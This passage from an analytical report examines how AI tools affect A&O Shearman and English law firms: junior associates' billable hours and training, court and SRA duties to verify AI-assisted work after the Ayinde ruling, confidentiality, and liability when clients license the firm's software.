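The firm could lower the target. It could also credit associates for the value of the fixed-fee work they finish, however many hours it takes. If a job used to take an associate 20 hours and now takes 14, the associate would still get credit for 20. The firm would have to keep this credit separate from the hours on a client's bill and update it as the tools improve.

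Partners also depend on the hours that junior lawyers bill. In the earlier example, each newly qualified associate who billed 1,600 hours a year left £226,000 for the partners. If clients buy fewer of those hours, partners have to charge more for the rest, sell more work or employ fewer associates.

Suppose a practice has 20 junior associates and AI saves 30% of the time on half of their work. The practice needs 15% fewer junior hours, which is the work of three people. If it brings in about 18% more work, it can keep all 20. If it doesn't, it will probably hire fewer juniors before it dismisses anyone.

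Clients are pushing in that direction. Day asked how clients could keep paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost. Pia Sarma, deputy general counsel of the newspaper publisher News UK, didn't want to pay for someone to attend a meeting and spend hours typing up notes. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has predicted that a smaller "expert cadre" of better-trained lawyers and judges will supervise AI (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*).

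The available figures don't yet show a collapse in junior work. In PwC's 2025 survey, the most junior associates at large firms billed slightly more hours than the year before, while the most experienced billed fewer. If AI had already taken over much of the juniors' work, their hours should have fallen first. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 2026 figures will be a better test.

A&O Shearman's cuts to its partnership and its London support departments don't show it either, since neither group was made up of junior lawyers. The firm didn't attribute any job losses to AI in the results it published in 2026.

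Hiring fewer juniors would raise profit quickly, but the damage would take years to appear. Most of the 33 lawyers the firm promoted to partner in its latest financial year started their careers long before it first tried Harvey. If the firm halved its intake in 2027, it might not run short of partnership candidates until the late 2030s, by which time many of today's partners will have retired.

### How juniors learn to check

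Junior lawyers traditionally learned by doing routine work. A trainee who has read 200 loan agreements knows what a normal repayment clause looks like and notices when one is odd. Clients paid for much of that practice. If software reads the agreements and clients refuse to pay for a junior to read them too, the firm has to pay for the training itself.

In June 2026 the consultancy Positive Group warned that City law firms were "sleepwalking into a crisis of judgment", according to *City law firms 'sleepwalking into a crisis' over AI overreliance* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). The consultancy's report found that firms were adding AI to their old ways of working. Lawyers with heavy workloads and billing targets were accepting AI's answers without questioning them properly, and juniors were losing the document review and basic research they used to learn from.

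Francesca Bennetts, the A&O Shearman partner, told City AM that critical thinking, creativity and attention to detail make a good lawyer with or without AI. Patrick Mischo expects lawyers' judgment to matter more. Both are probably right about which skills matter, but Positive Group was concerned about how juniors will acquire them. The firm's training problem gets worse if judgment becomes more valuable while the work that used to develop it disappears.

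The research gives some grounds for optimism. In the Minnesota trial, students who had used AI to learn an area of law still did better when they later applied it without AI. But the trial covered only one topic over a short period, so it is weak evidence about lawyers who have relied on AI for five years.

*Lawyers warned they carry the can for juniors using AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the Law Society's president, Brett Dixon, warned of a "catastrophic gap" in future legal skills. The guidance describes AI as "no substitute for junior lawyers", and supervisors must make sure that it doesn't replace juniors' opportunities to learn, including how to spot errors and unsupported statements. It also suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. That is sensible advice for a partner, but trainees may not yet know enough to follow it.

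Lord Sales proposed training future lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it later. Sarma suggested more secondments, in which juniors spend some months working inside a client's business. This teaches them what the client cares about, but it may not involve reading many loan agreements.

The 3% rule could help here. To test a contract tool, lawyers have to read old agreements without it and agree on the right answers. This is close to the work that juniors are losing, and it also lets them compare their answers with a colleague's and the software's. At five hours an agreement, an associate's 48 hours a year would cover nine or ten agreements, far fewer than juniors used to read, so the firm would need to give them more than the minimum hours.

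### What courts and the regulator require

English lawyers remain responsible for their work when they use AI. The leading ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put false material before a court. In one, a claim about housing for a homeless man, a trainee barrister working for a law centre had cited five court cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the judge who first heard the claim could not tell whether she had. He ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

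The High Court held that lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI, so a takeover partner at A&O Shearman can't avoid it by having an associate do the research.

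A lawyer who puts a false citation before a court will probably be referred to the regulator. The court can also order the lawyer to pay costs or begin proceedings for contempt, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it to be true, so carelessness alone is not enough. In the worst deliberate cases, the court can refer the lawyer to the police. The court expects to limit its response to public criticism only in exceptional cases.

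The judges also said that managing partners must take practical steps to make sure everyone at their firms understands these duties, and that in future cases the court will ask whether they did. Allen & Overy's 2023 position that lawyers needed no training to use Harvey would be much harder to defend now.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. The number is a poor guide to errors in work like A&O Shearman's contract reviews. An opponent can discover an invented case in minutes by searching for it, but a missed clause in a private contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute years later.

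In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a formal warning, *Misuse of AI*. Solicitors are responsible for their work however they prepare it, and supervisors are responsible for the people they manage. Firms also need effective systems for supervision and for controlling the risks of AI. A solicitor who ignores the warning risks disciplinary action.

The SRA was also worried about confidentiality. Firms may put client information into an AI system only if their contracts and technology suitably protect it, and they must not let anyone train a model on it without explicit authority. In one immigration case, a tribunal said that putting a client's letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT amounts to publishing them. The client may then permanently lose the right to keep legal advice secret from an opponent.

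The Law Society thinks a firm probably doesn't need a client's consent to use AI within its own secure systems, but should be open about it. A firm that ran something like the 2022 Harvey trial today would probably mention it in the letter setting out its terms.

These duties also limit how much time AI can save. If a tool drafts a research memo in a minute and a lawyer needs three hours to check its sources, the client pays for those three hours. Checking for only half an hour would make the memo cheaper, but the lawyer would take on more risk.

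### When the client runs the software

According to Chronicle.lu, the firm promises that qualified lawyers will remain responsible for "all legal advice". It is less clear whether that promise applies when a client licenses a tool and uses it without asking the firm for advice.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a 130-page statement on liability for harm caused by AI. A&O Shearman interprets it to mean that contracts will probably be the main way to decide who is liable, and that negligence law will usually apply where there is no contract. Slaughter and May reads it similarly and adds that cases without a contract are harder. The statement is the fullest guide so far to how English courts might approach these disputes, though it is not binding law.

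To use invented figures, suppose a bank pays A&O Shearman £100,000 a year for software that checks its loans. The software misses an amendment that added a French borrower, the bank's lawyer doesn't notice, and the bank loses £2 million. If the licence limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, the bank bears at least £1.9 million of the loss. If the bank had hired the firm's lawyers to review the loans instead, it could have claimed for negligent advice, and the liability limit would probably have been much higher. A client should read both limits before deciding that the software is cheaper.

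When lawyers build a tool, it can be hard to separate software from advice. The amendment might be missing from the results because a program failed to read a scanned page, which is a technical fault. Or a partner might have misunderstood French law when writing a rule, in which case the bank has in effect relied on bad legal advice. The bank would want the licence to treat the second error like any other mistake by its lawyers, while the firm would prefer one low liability limit for all errors. Disputes over this could become common if the 3% rule leads to many more specialist tools.

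The firm may try to recover its losses from its technology suppliers, but that also depends on its contracts. The taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen, according to *AI liability clarified?*. Another law firm that licenses the tool still answers to its own client and to the SRA, and would have to pursue A&O Shearman under the licence to recover any losses.

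The taskforce thought a lawyer might also be liable for not using AI where a competent lawyer would have used it. The Law Society replied that neither it nor the SRA has told solicitors when they must use AI, and that it has no plans to do so. A court could still decide that a reasonable lawyer would have run a reliable tool over 6,000 loan documents instead of reading a sample. A&O Shearman would then have to use such tools on suitable work, even where slower methods would bring in more fees.
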